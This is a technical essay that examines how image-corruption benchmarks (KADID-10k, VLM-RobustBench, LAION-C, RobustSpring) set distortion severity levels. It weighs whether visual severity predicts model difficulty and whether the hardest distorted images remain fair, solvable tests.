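Hand-chosen levels do better when judged by people's ratings in KADID-10k, a collection that image-quality researchers made by applying 25 kinds of distortion at five levels to 81 photographs. *Local SVD-Entropy Maps as a Complementary Structural Representation* (2026) describes how each rater saw a distorted picture next to its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). Each of the 10,125 distorted pictures received 30 ratings.

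Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026), in *DistortBench*, went back to the raw ratings because they wanted to reuse these distortions in a test of their own:

| Severity level in KADID-10k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating (lower = worse) | 4.08 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.50 | 2.01 |
| Standard deviation across pictures | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The mean rating falls by about half a point with each increase in severity level, and for 22 of the 25 distortions it never rises. Among the other three, the rating for colour shift rises very slightly from level 4 to level 5. Raters preferred sharpening and contrast change at mild to moderate strengths before the ratings fell, as might be expected, since photographers apply both on purpose.

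So people can set severity levels by hand and get the order right. According to Goyal and colleagues, the KADID-10k team adjusted the settings manually until quality seemed to fall in roughly equal steps, and then asked crowd workers to judge the quality. Steps that looked equal sometimes required very unequal changes in the settings, as with the JPEG quality values of 43, 36, 24, 7 and 4.

KADID-10k's ratings don't validate ImageNet-C's severity levels, because the two datasets use different schedules. ImageNet-C's JPEG quality falls from 25 at level 1 to 7 at level 5, so its level 1 is close to KADID-10k's level 3 and its level 5 matches KADID-10k's level 4. The steady fall in the table also isn't evidence about ImageNet-C's elastic transformation, which KADID-10k doesn't include.

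The standard deviations are larger than the half-point steps between levels, so the level number is a poor guide to any single picture. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a picture drawn at random from level 3 has about a 35% chance of a better rating than one drawn from level 2. The chance that a level 5 picture is rated better than a level 1 picture is about 2%.

Even experienced viewers find it difficult to judge a distortion's strength without seeing the original picture. Goyal and colleagues asked three people with imaging experience to identify the type and level of distortion in 256 pictures, choosing from four options and without the originals. On average, they chose the right type 84% of the time and the right level 70% of the time. Two of the four options always had the right level, so guessing would have scored 50% on level. Designers who pick settings by looking at examples can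 compare them with the original, which should make the task easier.

Raters also judged how annoying the damage was and were not asked what the photograph showed, so their ratings are evidence of perceived strength but only indirect evidence of difficulty. A metric can't simply replace the ratings either. *A comprehensive evaluation of full-reference image quality assessment algorithms on KADID-10k* (2019) tested 29 metrics against them and found that several, including a multi-scale version of SSIM, did markedly better on mild distortions than on the strong ones that corruption benchmarks rely on heavily.

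### Harder for models?

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in text. For *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 of these models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on distorted pictures. They used 42 corruptions at three levels (low, mid and high) and seven transformations without levels, such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in total. They chose their own distortion strength for each level, even for corruptions that also appear in ImageNet-C, and they describe the levels as visually ordered.

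The questions came from samples of two multiple-choice sets: 869 questions on perception and reasoning from MMBench, and 532 ten-option questions on professional subjects from MMMU-Pro. The main results cover nine models. Removing the images lowered their accuracy by 47 percentage points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro, so much less of the accuracy on MMMU-Pro depended on the images and could be lost to corruption.

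On average the levels worked. The published rates of changed answers imply a mean loss on MMBench of 0.7 points at low severity, 1.9 at mid and 4.6 at high. On MMMU-Pro the losses were 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7. The individual corruptions varied far more, as the mean losses of three models from the InternVL family on MMBench show:

| Loss in percentage points | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic transformation | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
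| Pixelation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Solarisation (inverts bright pixels) | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Glass blur | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

For the elastic transformation, a higher severity number does mean a stronger distortion and a harder image. Its published schedule raises a single multiplier from 30 to 80 to 180, and the loss rises with it. For glass blur, the relationship is reversed.

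Saxena and colleagues checked each corruption for each model and recorded a violation if the loss was higher at low severity than at mid, or higher at mid than at high. They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. They also calculated Spearman's rank correlation between severity level and loss, which is 1 when the three losses are in the expected order and −1 when the order is reversed. It averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

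They conclude that visual severity is an unreliable guide to difficulty. In their most striking example, high-severity darkening, which leaves a tenth of the original brightness, lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 1.6 points, while low-severity glass blur lowered them by 8.1.

The darkening figure is in doubt. A separate breakdown gives a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, but only 3.1% of their answers went from right to wrong, and a net loss can't be larger than that, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Heavy darkening still causes a smaller loss than glass blur. Across all nine models, 4.2% of answers went from right to wrong under heavy darkening, so the true loss is at most about half of glass blur's.

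### How much of the disorder is chance?

Three losses can fall in six orders, and only one matches the order of severity. If severity had no effect on difficulty, about 83% of cases would be violations and the average correlation would be zero. Both question sets had clearly fewer violations and a clearly higher average correlation than that.

Saxena and colleagues fixed the random numbers behind each corruption, so a second run on the same questions would use the same distorted pictures. They argue that sampling variation therefore can't explain their violations. But the 869 questions are a sample from a set of 4,329, and another sample would have produced somewhat different losses.

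The size of this error depends on how many answers change. Let *b* be the share of questions that a model gets right in one condition and wrong in another, and *c* the share that go the other way. With *n* questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

At low severity on MMBench, 1.79% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, so the standard error of a typical drop in accuracy is about 0.6 points. The test for violations compares two severity levels, but the paper doesn't report how many answers changed between them. If a model is right at one level and wrong at another, one of those results must differ from its result on the clean image, so the number of changes between two levels can't exceed the sum of their changes from clean. The standard error is therefore at most 0.9 points between low and mid severity and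 1.2 points between mid and high.

Chance could therefore plausibly produce a reversal of up to about 2 points for one model and a typical corruption. The solarisation results in the table above fall within that range. From low to mid severity, the loss stayed the same for one of the three InternVL models, rose slightly for another, and fell from 8.1 to 7.3 points (seven questions) for the third. Any reversal in JPEG compression, where the average losses differ by a few tenths of a point, would also fall within the 2-point range.

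Harmless corruptions like these could account for most of the violations. On MMBench, a quarter of the model and corruption pairs lost no more than 1 point at high severity. If severity had no effect on those pairs, five sixths of them would be out of order by chance, which would account for 21 of the 30 percentage points. On MMMU-Pro, half of the pairs lost 1 point or less, and the same calculation gives 41 of the 56. These estimates are rough and probably too high, since some small losses will be real and some levels will tie. The exact violation rates are also uncertain, because the text counts only strict reversals while the caption to the results seems to count ties as well.

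MMMU-Pro was unlikely to show a clear order across severity levels. The average loss grew by only 0.5 points from low to mid severity and 0.8 from mid to high, and with 532 questions the standard error for a single comparison could be as large as 1.3 to 1.6 points. The high violation rate is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning questions respond to severity in some special way.

Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal under glass blur. The loss for Gemma, one of the nine models, fell from 10.7 points at low severity to 5.5 at high. Even if Gemma's result had differed between the two levels on a quarter of all questions, the standard error of this 5.2-point drop would be only 1.7 points. The average loss also falls from low to mid to high on both question sets, which is hard to attribute to an unlucky sample. The gap between glass blur and darkening is far too large for chance.

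### A poor guide or a poor schedule?

Saxena and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models process pictures. Most vision-language models cut a picture into small square patches and turn each into a list of numbers. Glass blur jumbles the detail inside a patch, whereas darkening leaves it in place. They note that turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 corruptions caused at high severity, although it doesn't degrade the picture. On this account, the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", and how bad a picture looks to a person is the wrong thing to measure.

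This explanation has problems. High shot noise doesn't move any objects, yet it lowered the scores of Gemma and the InternVL models by 12 to 13 points. Flipping the picture changes the correct answer to some questions about position and makes any writing much harder to read. The largest drops, about 30 points, came from enlarging the picture sixfold. Enlargement by itself discards almost no information, so another step, perhaps a crop back to the original size, may have caused them.

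Alternatively, the schedules may be flawed. The designers labelled settings "low" and "high" separately for each corruption, and they report no ratings or measurements that put glass blur and darkening on one scale. If low glass blur is a fairly strong distortion, its 8.1-point loss is not paradoxical. A milder setting would have caused a smaller loss, and the designers could have labelled that one "low" instead.

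This seems to me the better explanation for glass blur's reversed order. The published schedule gives the width of the blur, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3 pixels, but not the swap distance or the number of passes. If those stayed fixed, every level jumbled the pixels equally, and the higher levels then smoothed the result more. Averaging neighbouring pixels is a standard way to remove noise, so the high setting could have repaired some of the damage that remained at the low setting. ImageNet-C's version increases the swap distance from 1 to 4 pixels, so the reversal may not occur there.

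Darkening is harder to explain by a bad schedule. A mid-grey pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.05, and a picture made up of such pixels would score about 7 dB, a stronger distortion by PSNR than any ImageNet-C corruption in the COCO measurements. The picture would look almost black on an ordinary screen, but it would still have about 26 of the usual 256 brightness values, and all its edges would be in the same place. Whatever severity number the designers had given this setting, it would be a large change that does the models little harm. This one clear case shows that strength and difficulty are different things, although it can't show how often they diverge.

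So far, the claim that visual severity predicts difficulty poorly is well supported across corruptions, but the evidence is much weaker within a single corruption. Settling the question would take independent ratings of distortion strength and model accuracy for the same images, across many corruptions. KADID-10k has the ratings and VLM-RobustBench has the accuracy, but they use different images and settings. An engineer looking for the strength at which her model starts to fail can reasonably rely on the order of the levels for Gaussian noise. With glass blur or the elastic transformation, she could see the model fail at level 1 and succeed at level 3, and wrongly conclude that it had handled a stronger distortion.

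## Are the hardest images still fair?

A failure at the top severity level is evidence about robustness only if the distorted image is a fair test. Its label must still be correct, and the image must be solvable, meaning it still holds enough information to recover the label. An image can meet one condition without the other. If a solid black rectangle covers the dog in a photograph, the label "dog" is still correct, but nobody could work it out from the image. Mirroring a photograph of a woman holding a cup in her left hand leaves the image clear but makes the label "left" wrong.

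### Solvable by whom?

Whether an image counts as solvable depends on who or what has to solve it. One standard is that people can still recognise the object. A looser one is that a model can do so after training on that very distortion. The loosest is that some method could do so, even if nobody has found it. For a corruption *c*, the best accuracy that any method could reach is

$$A^*=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P\big(y\mid c(x)\big)\right]$$

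Here *P* is the probability of each label given the distorted image, and the ideal method always picks the most probable label. Nobody can compute *A*\* for photographs, because that would require knowing every photograph that could have led to a given distorted image. But neither a person nor a model can be expected to beat it on new images, so good results from either show that the information is there, though bad results don't show that it is missing.

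Whether an image is still fair also depends on the list of labels. A terrier too blurred for anyone to pick out its breed from ImageNet's list is easy to label when the list groups all breeds as "dog".

Early laboratory comparisons, such as *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018) and *Human and DNN classification performance on images with quality distortions* (Dodge and Karam, 2019), used people as the natural standard. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites both as showing that people vastly outperformed the best networks of the time. A distorted picture that people can read is a fair test, so a network that can't read it is at fault, but this argument works only as long as people outperform networks.

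### The design of LAION-C

Many vision models are trained on LAION, a collection of billions of images from the web. Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test such models on distortions too artificial to be common even in LAION. They started with a larger pool of distortions, found that current models handled the simpler ones well, and kept six that challenged the models and varied in difficulty for people.

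| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each square tile with a patch of another photograph that has a similar average colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Shifts random rectangles sideways, separates the colour channels and overlays horizontal lines | 4 rectangles, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 rectangles, shifted by 200% |
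| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short coloured strokes | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes 16-pixel squares cut from other photographs at random places | 100 squares | 1,200 squares |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | by 50 | by 150 to 255 |

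The paper describes the Mosaic numbers both as tile sizes and as the number of tiles along each side. Only tile size fits the results, because accuracy falls as the number rises, and images rebuilt from many tiny tiles are easier to recognize than those rebuilt from a few large ones.

Each distortion has a rationale. Geometric Shapes, for instance, tests whether a model can perceive a partly hidden object as a whole, which even infants can do. Mosaic and Stickers test whether it can perceive the whole image without being misled by the fragments.

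The labels are 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and musical instrument, which Li and colleagues formed from 285 ImageNet categories. They adopted this simplification from the 2018 experiments because tests with hundreds of classes are impractical for people. They also checked the photographs by hand and removed any that showed objects from two of the classes or required specific cultural knowledge. The final set has 273 photographs per class. Applying six distortions at five levels each gives 131,040 images.

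### What "either" permits

Li and colleagues chose the settings so that accuracy would decline gradually from nearly perfect to chance, which is 6.25% with 16 classes. They first tuned the top level until "either humans or a contemporary vision model (ViT-B)" performed at chance, then set the lower levels. ViT-B is a medium-sized vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of small patches.

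This rule is more explicit than anything in the ImageNet-C paper, but because of the word "either", three very different kinds of image would qualify as level 5. Some images might be classified correctly by people but not by ViT-B, so they are plainly solvable. ViT-B might correctly classify others that people can't, which means the information is present even though the images fail the human standard. On the rest, both might be guessing, and then nobody knows whether any information is left.

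The rule guarantees that the top level is difficult for someone, but not that anyone can solve it. A small change, requiring one of the two to be at chance and the other clearly above it, would have guaranteed that every top level was solvable.

Tuning LAION-C against ViT-B also makes its difficulty depend partly on one network's weaknesses, a problem it shares with MNIST-C. Models closely related to ViT-B may score lower on LAION-C's top levels than equally capable models of another design.

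### People in the laboratory

Twenty students took part in the human experiment, and Li and colleagues excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. Each of the other 19 classified 600 distorted pictures, which gave 11,400 answers. The students sat in a dark cabin with their chins on a rest, 65 centimetres from the screen. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds before 16 icons replaced it, and the student then had 2 seconds to click one.

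Each student saw five blocks of 60 pictures with one distortion and five with another, so only about six people saw any given distortion. Each of them saw about 60 pictures at each of its levels.

| Accuracy in %, averaged over levels | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
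| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The model in each row is the best of the 18 for which Li and colleagues give detailed results, none of which were fine-tuned on these distortions. A person's average comes from 300 pictures and has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the top three rows are close to ties. In the bottom three, the models' lead is far too large to be due to chance.

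Over all six distortions, the strongest model, a large vision transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5%, and the average person scored 47.0%. The paper's "best human observer" score of 55.2% combines several students' results. It is the average of the best scores on each distortion, and no student saw more than two distortions. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Both models are from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what multimodal models can do now.

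Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people. This matters for fairness because human failure no longer shows that a picture is unreadable. People got about half of the Luminance Checkerboard pictures right, while one model got nearly all of them right.

The students could probably have done better in other conditions. They practised on 90 pictures, half clean and half with distortions that did not appear in the main test, because Li and colleagues wanted to prevent them from adapting. They had little time to look, and the chin rest kept them from stepping back until the tiles of a mosaic blended together, which would have made it easier to read. The results therefore show what people recognise at a glance in an unfamiliar distortion. This is a reasonable comparison for a model that was not trained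 on that distortion, but it underestimates what people could learn to see.

### Do people and models see the same thing?

If models succeeded on the same pictures as people, they would probably be using similar evidence. Li and colleagues checked this with a measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a person 50%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 50% of pictures. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is 0.3. A κ of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

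The paper reports κ values between 0 and 0.4, similar to those in earlier research with older models. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. That is plausible, but each picture went to only one person, so we cannot tell from the data how often two people fail on the same picture. If two people would also have had a κ of 0.4, that value for a model would be unremarkable.

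### Is any signal left?

Li and colleagues knew that readers might suspect some of their pictures of being impossible, so they ran a test. They took a very large vision transformer (ViT-H), which had already learned from two billion web images and then from ImageNet, and trained it further on the LAION-C distortions. This extra training is called fine-tuning. It used more than 336,000 distorted pictures made from ImageNet's training photographs, so the model had seen the kinds of distortion but not the test photographs. These are its accuracies afterwards:

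| Accuracy in % after fine-tuning | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 96.3 | 93.0 | 88.7 | 69.6 | 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 95.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 98.6 | 97.5 | 95.4 | 94.2 | 93.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 92.5 |
| Geometric Shapes | 99.4 | 98.6 | 93.6 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 98.8 | 96.5 | 63.7 | 31.8 | 14.3 |

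This is a convincing answer for most of LAION-C, since the model got more than 85% right in 24 of the 30 combinations of distortion and level. The strongest Vertical Lines pictures are a good example of hard but fair images. The model scored 19.4% on them before fine-tuning and 90.0% after, and the best human participant in the laboratory beat every model that had not been fine-tuned.

Even the fine-tuned model got most pictures wrong at Mosaic level 5 and Stickers levels 4 and 5. Li and colleagues concede that these two distortions "might have been too difficult at the highest intensity levels". Still, the model's 14.3% accuracy on Stickers is well above chance. With 4,368 pictures at each level, random guessing would almost always score within about a percentage point of 6.25%. If the model recognized some pictures and guessed the rest, it recognized about 9% of the Stickers pictures. The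 same calculation gives 44% for Mosaic.

The Stickers figures need caution. The row above averages 61.0%, but a summary table in the same paper gives 67.4%. If the summary were right and the whole gap came from level 5, accuracy there would be about 46% instead of 14.3%. The gap between the two tables is much larger for Stickers and Geometric Shapes before fine-tuning. For Geometric Shapes, one implies an average of 12% and the other gives 64%, so it isn't safe to say how much fine-tuning helped with either distortion.

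The fine-tuned scores are better read as a lower bound on what is possible, although Li and colleagues describe them as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach. Another model, without any fine-tuning on LAION-C, averaged 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, slightly above the fine-tuned model's 97.8%. Li and colleagues also say that more careful fine-tuning might bring further gains. A better-trained model might therefore solve more of the Stickers pictures, but the settings give reasons to doubt that it would solve many.

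### What remains of the photograph

Li and colleagues estimate that Stickers covers about 66% of the object at level 1 and 92% at level 5, but these numbers don't fit their description of the program. The other settings imply pictures 224 pixels wide. At level 1, the program adds 100 squares, each 16 pixels wide, with a total area equal to 51% of the picture. Because some squares overlap, they would hide roughly 40% to 45% of an object in the middle if scattered evenly. At level 5, the 1,200 squares have six times the area of the picture and would hide more than 99% of the object. If the description is right, the estimates make level 1 look too severe and level 5 too mild.

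A model's accuracy can differ widely between perturbations that cover about the same share of the object. By the same estimates, Geometric Shapes hides 93% of the object at level 5 and Stickers hides 92%, yet the fine-tuned model scored 73.7% on Geometric Shapes and only 14.3% on Stickers. The type of covering may explain some of this difference. A star or a circle is easy to recognise as an addition to the photograph, but a sticker is itself a piece of a photograph, so the model has to distinguish its fragments from those of the original.

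For Mosaic, the settings show quite precisely what survives. Each tile keeps roughly the average colour of the area it replaced and nothing else. The number of tiles is therefore the number of colours that remain:

| Mosaic, severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of tiles | 3,100 | 1,400 | 780 | 200 | 64 |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning, % | 96.3 | 93.0 | 88.7 | 69.6 | 47.7 |

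At level 5, the original photograph is reduced to eight by eight pixels and obscured by detail from other pictures. No method can recover a dog's ears from that. Surprisingly, the model still got almost half of the pictures right, most likely because it didn't need to see the object.

### Signal from the background

The fine-tuning test shows that the distorted pictures contain information that predicts the label, but that information may not come from the object. Photographs of fish often contain blue water, and photographs of chairs often contain a floor and a wall. A model that had learned these patterns from hundreds of thousands of examples could do better than chance even with the object completely hidden. Mosaic level 5 keeps this sort of information, since 64 colours are enough to show a large blue area.

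Stickers may hide less of the background than of the subject for another reason. The edges of a photograph usually show background, and if the program places only squares that fit completely inside the frame, the edges are covered least often. At level 5, almost two thirds of the outermost line of pixels would then still be visible, while the centre would be almost completely covered.

Li and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the fine-tuned model probably uses features that people would not, and that they fine-tuned it only to measure how much learnable signal remained. They also suspect that some models without fine-tuning classify heavily stickered pictures from the visible background. They suggest that EVA models do well on covered pictures because they were trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

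There is independent evidence that models trained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures to captions, depend on backgrounds. One dataset in *SwordBench* contains animals in usual and unusual settings, such as polar bears on ice and on grass. CLIP models did markedly worse when the setting was unusual. The model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned had been trained with CLIP on LAION.

Li and colleagues recommend LAION-C as a measure of how well a model recognises objects despite unexpected distortion. For that purpose, a correct answer based on a strip of sea at the edge of the frame is as misleading as an unfair failure. People also use the background, and it is a legitimate clue if the goal is only to find the most probable label. *A*\* is the right standard for that goal, and a picture is fair if anything in it predicts the answer.

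A further experiment could separate the information in the object from the information in the rest of the photograph. Researchers could cut the object out of every photograph, fill the hole with grey, apply the distortion and fine-tune the model again. A fall in accuracy on Stickers level 5 from 14% to 6% would mean that the few visible fragments of the object had helped the model, while no change would mean that they had contributed nothing.

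### When the label stops being true

Li and colleagues say their distortions change the pictures but not the relation between picture and label. Their manual filtering supports this, because it removed photographs with two possible answers. But Mosaic and Stickers then add pieces of other ImageNet photographs, which can again give an image more than one possible answer.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o described a level 4 mosaic as a set of small images, many of them of butterflies, and answered "butterfly". The benchmark's label was "fruit". Li and colleagues give this as a case of a model inventing visual impressions, and it may be one, but the tiles came from other photographs, and some could have contained butterflies. GPT-4o had been asked for the main object and told to expect strong distortion, so "fruit" is the more defensible answer, but that label describes the photograph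 before the program replaced every part of it.

In object detection, the labels can become wrong even when the picture is easy to read, as with the elastic transformation and its outdated boxes. The cost to a detector is easy to calculate. Detectors earn credit according to how well their box overlaps the one in the key, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. If an object of width *w* moves sideways by a distance *d*, a perfect box around its new position has an overlap of

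$$\frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

Becker and colleagues use the standard COCO score, which averages results over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. If a bus 100 pixels wide moves by 10 pixels, a detector that locates it perfectly has an overlap of 0.82 with the outdated box and passes seven of the ten thresholds. If every object moved by a tenth of its width, a flawless detector would score 70% instead of 100%. If they all moved by a fifth of their width, it would score 40%.

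These errors would be largest at levels 1 and 2, where the elastic transformation moves objects farthest. A shift of 5 pixels, about the limit at level 3, would make the bus miss only one threshold. The errors are simple to fix in principle, because the program calculates how far to move each pixel and could move the boxes too.

### Does an impossible level do any harm?

One response to an unfair level is to drop it, as *SwordBench* did with ImageNet-C's level 5. This makes sense given what the benchmark tests. It computes a direction in a model's internal representation that corresponds to a corruption, such as glass blur, removes it, and checks whether the model gives the same answer as it did for the clean picture. If the corruption has erased the object from the pixels, no change to the representation can restore it.

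Their task had only ten classes, including tractor, pizza and goldfish, and was much easier than telling terriers apart. To argue that level 5 images are too damaged even for this task, they present example pictures and a chart in which CLIP's accuracy falls furthest at level 5. Neither can show that the pictures are unsolvable, because accuracy could also fall furthest at a level that was difficult but fair. A fine-tuning test like the one for LAION-C would be better evidence.

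Li and colleagues defend extreme distortion levels by appealing to psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. An audiologist plays tones from clearly audible to inaudible to find the loudness at which the patient starts guessing. The inaudible tones are fair because they only mark the end of the performance curve. Similarly, a distortion level at which everyone fails shows that the test covers the full range, and it leaves room for better models.

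This is a good defence if the result is a curve or a threshold. A hearing test gives the quietest tone the patient could hear, not the percentage of tones she heard. LAION-C's headline score is like that percentage because it averages accuracy over all five levels.

If one model gets 80% right over levels 1 to 4, another gets 70%, and level 5 is so hard that both can only guess, their averages over all five levels are 65.3% and 57.3%. The order is the same, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8, and both models look much less robust than they are on pictures that anyone could solve.

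ImageNet-C's mCE, which measures a model's errors relative to AlexNet's, behaves similarly. Suppose the model's error rates at levels 1 to 4 are 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The ratio of their sums is 180 to 300, or 60%. If both then fail on practically every picture at level 5, the ratio becomes 280 to 400, or 70%. The model's advantage looks smaller because of pictures on which no model could have had an advantage.

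A completely impossible level does little harm to a ranking but distorts any claim about how well a model performs. On LAION-C, the fine-tuned model averages 86% to 88%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. EVA-G's 67.5% is therefore about 20 points below a score that a model has reached, although it is 32 points below a perfect score.

A nearly impossible level can make a benchmark more misleading than a completely impossible one, where every model guesses and gets the same score. If a little background remains visible, models that exploit it score higher, and readers will mistake this for better recognition of distorted objects. Stickers alone accounts for almost half of EVA-G's 10-point lead over ViT-H before fine-tuning. Some of that share may come from the milder levels, where much of the object is still visible, but the average doesn't separate the levels.

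Designers could keep the extreme levels in the published curves but leave them out of the average. They would need to set the rule for excluding levels before seeing which models do well. For example, a level might count only if people or a fine-tuned model classify at least half of its pictures correctly. By the fine-tuned scores, 27 of LAION-C's 30 combinations of distortion and level would count. Mosaic level 5 and Stickers levels 4 and 5 would count only if people passed them. The rule would still admit pictures that a model solves from the background, so designers would first have to run the experiment with the objects cut out.

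## Can severity be set by measurement instead of by eye?

A benchmark designer can set severity by choosing a measurable quantity and a target value for each severity level, then adjusting the blur width or noise strength until the images reach that value. Anyone can then check the levels. But the designer still has to choose the quantity and the target values, and the quantity she holds equal across perturbations determines which comparisons the benchmark can support.

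### Equal image similarity

ImageNet-C's corruptions ignore the depth of a scene. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) introduced 20 corruptions, most of which use the scene's geometry. Their fog thickens with distance, and their camera motion blurs near objects more than far ones. The settings for these corruptions didn't naturally correspond to ImageNet-C's five severity levels, so the researchers calibrated them with SSIM, which measures how similar two images are by comparing small windows of each. For motion blur, they adjusted each level until the average SSIM over all images matched that of ImageNet-C's motion blur at the same level.

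Matching severity by SSIM is a sensible way to compare two versions of one corruption. If a model does worse on the three-dimensional blur, readers can rule out the simplest explanation, that this blur changed the pictures more, at least as SSIM measures change. But the new levels keep whatever was arbitrary in the old ones, including uneven steps. Some of the new corruptions had no counterpart in ImageNet-C. For these, Kar and colleagues raised the strength while staying in "a similar SSIM range as the others", which leaves much more to judgement. They didn't use SSIM for changes of viewpoint, where it would score even a slight turn of the camera as heavy damage.

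Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) tried to balance strength across types of corruption in *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for models that estimate how each point moves between video frames, how far away it is, or both. It applies each of its 20 corruptions at only one level, because testing one model on all 20 can already produce 2.1 terabytes of data. They tuned each corruption until its SSIM reached a threshold of 0.7 for blur, colour changes, weather and loss of quality, or 0.2 for the four kinds of noise. The final values are between 0.70 and 0.75 for the first group and between 0.20 and 0.22 for noise.

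They explain that SSIM reacts less to blur than to noise, and the formula shows why. Their Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115 on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Assuming the usual constants, this noise lowers SSIM to about 0.78 in a window of foliage with a brightness standard deviation of 0.15. In a window of clear sky with a standard deviation of 0.01, SSIM falls to about 0.08, because the noise varies much more than the sky does. Blurring the same patch of sky would leave SSIM above 0.9. A picture with a lot of sky or bare wall therefore gets a very low score for noise that may not hide any object.

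Oei and colleagues chose an SSIM threshold of 0.2 for noise so that it would look about as strong as the other corruptions at 0.7, which means they still judged equal severity by eye. One threshold would have been enough if equal SSIM meant equal visible strength. Since SSIM does not equate noise with blur, there is also little reason to trust that it equates blur with fog or JPEG compression.

A threshold can also override a more meaningful setting. The fog in RobustSpring follows a physical model that includes a visibility range, the distance at which only 5% of an object's light gets through. Tuning for an SSIM of 0.70 produced a range of 45, presumably in metres, which is very dense fog. A benchmark for drivers might instead set the range to match conditions drivers encounter and accept the resulting SSIM.

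The calibration affects RobustSpring's scores too. A common way to define stability is to divide the change in a model's output *f* by the change in the image:

$$L=\frac{\lVert f(I)-f(I^c)\rVert}{\lVert I-I^c\rVert}$$

Here *I* is the clean image and *I<sup>c</sup>* the corrupted one. Oei and colleagues leave out the denominator because, after SSIM calibration, all the corrupted images differ from the originals by "a similar amount", but their settings suggest otherwise. The brightness corruption adds 0.39 to every pixel, while the noise typically changes a pixel by 0.115, so the two denominators differ by a factor of more than three before any clipping at black or white. One model's motion estimates shifted by 0.21 pixels under the brightness change and 1.49 pixels under the noise, a sevenfold difference that would be about 24-fold with the division. Leaving out the denominator can't change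 the order of two models on the same corruption, but it changes how much each corruption contributes to the average.

### What a choice among three pictures can prove

Oei and colleagues checked their thresholds with a user study covering contrast, fog, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation. Each page showed a clean frame and three versions with the same corruption, at SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2. Participants picked the version that looked "reasonably" corrupted, meaning clearly degraded but still recognisably close to the original. Over 14 sessions of 10 choices each, they picked the benchmark's setting 122 times out of 140 (87%), compared with about 47 expected from random clicking.

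The study shows that the settings are not absurd. But for most of the types, the benchmark's setting was the middle option, and the instructions practically described it by ruling out damage that was hardly visible or made the scene implausible. The alternatives were also far apart, so people who preferred 0.7 to 0.2 and 0.95 might have preferred 0.6 or 0.8 if offered either.

For noise, the benchmark's setting was the strongest of the three, so a clear preference for it would be good evidence that people tolerate a much lower SSIM for noise than for blur. However, the paper gives no breakdown by type. If each session had two pages per type, 28 of the 140 choices concerned noise. Participants could then have reached the total of 122 choices matching the benchmark by agreeing with it on 111 of the 112 choices for the other four types and on only 11 of the 28 for noise, which is little better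 than chance.

No participant compared noise with blur, so the study can't show that the two are equally strong. Testing that would require showing people a noisy frame beside a blurred one, asking which is more degraded, and adjusting the noise until they choose each equally often.

### A continuous scale of lost information

Another weakness of fixed levels is that one setting can damage two photographs very differently. Brightening a snow scene washes out its detail, while the same change may make a photograph taken at dusk easier to read. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures severity separately for each image, after applying the corruption.

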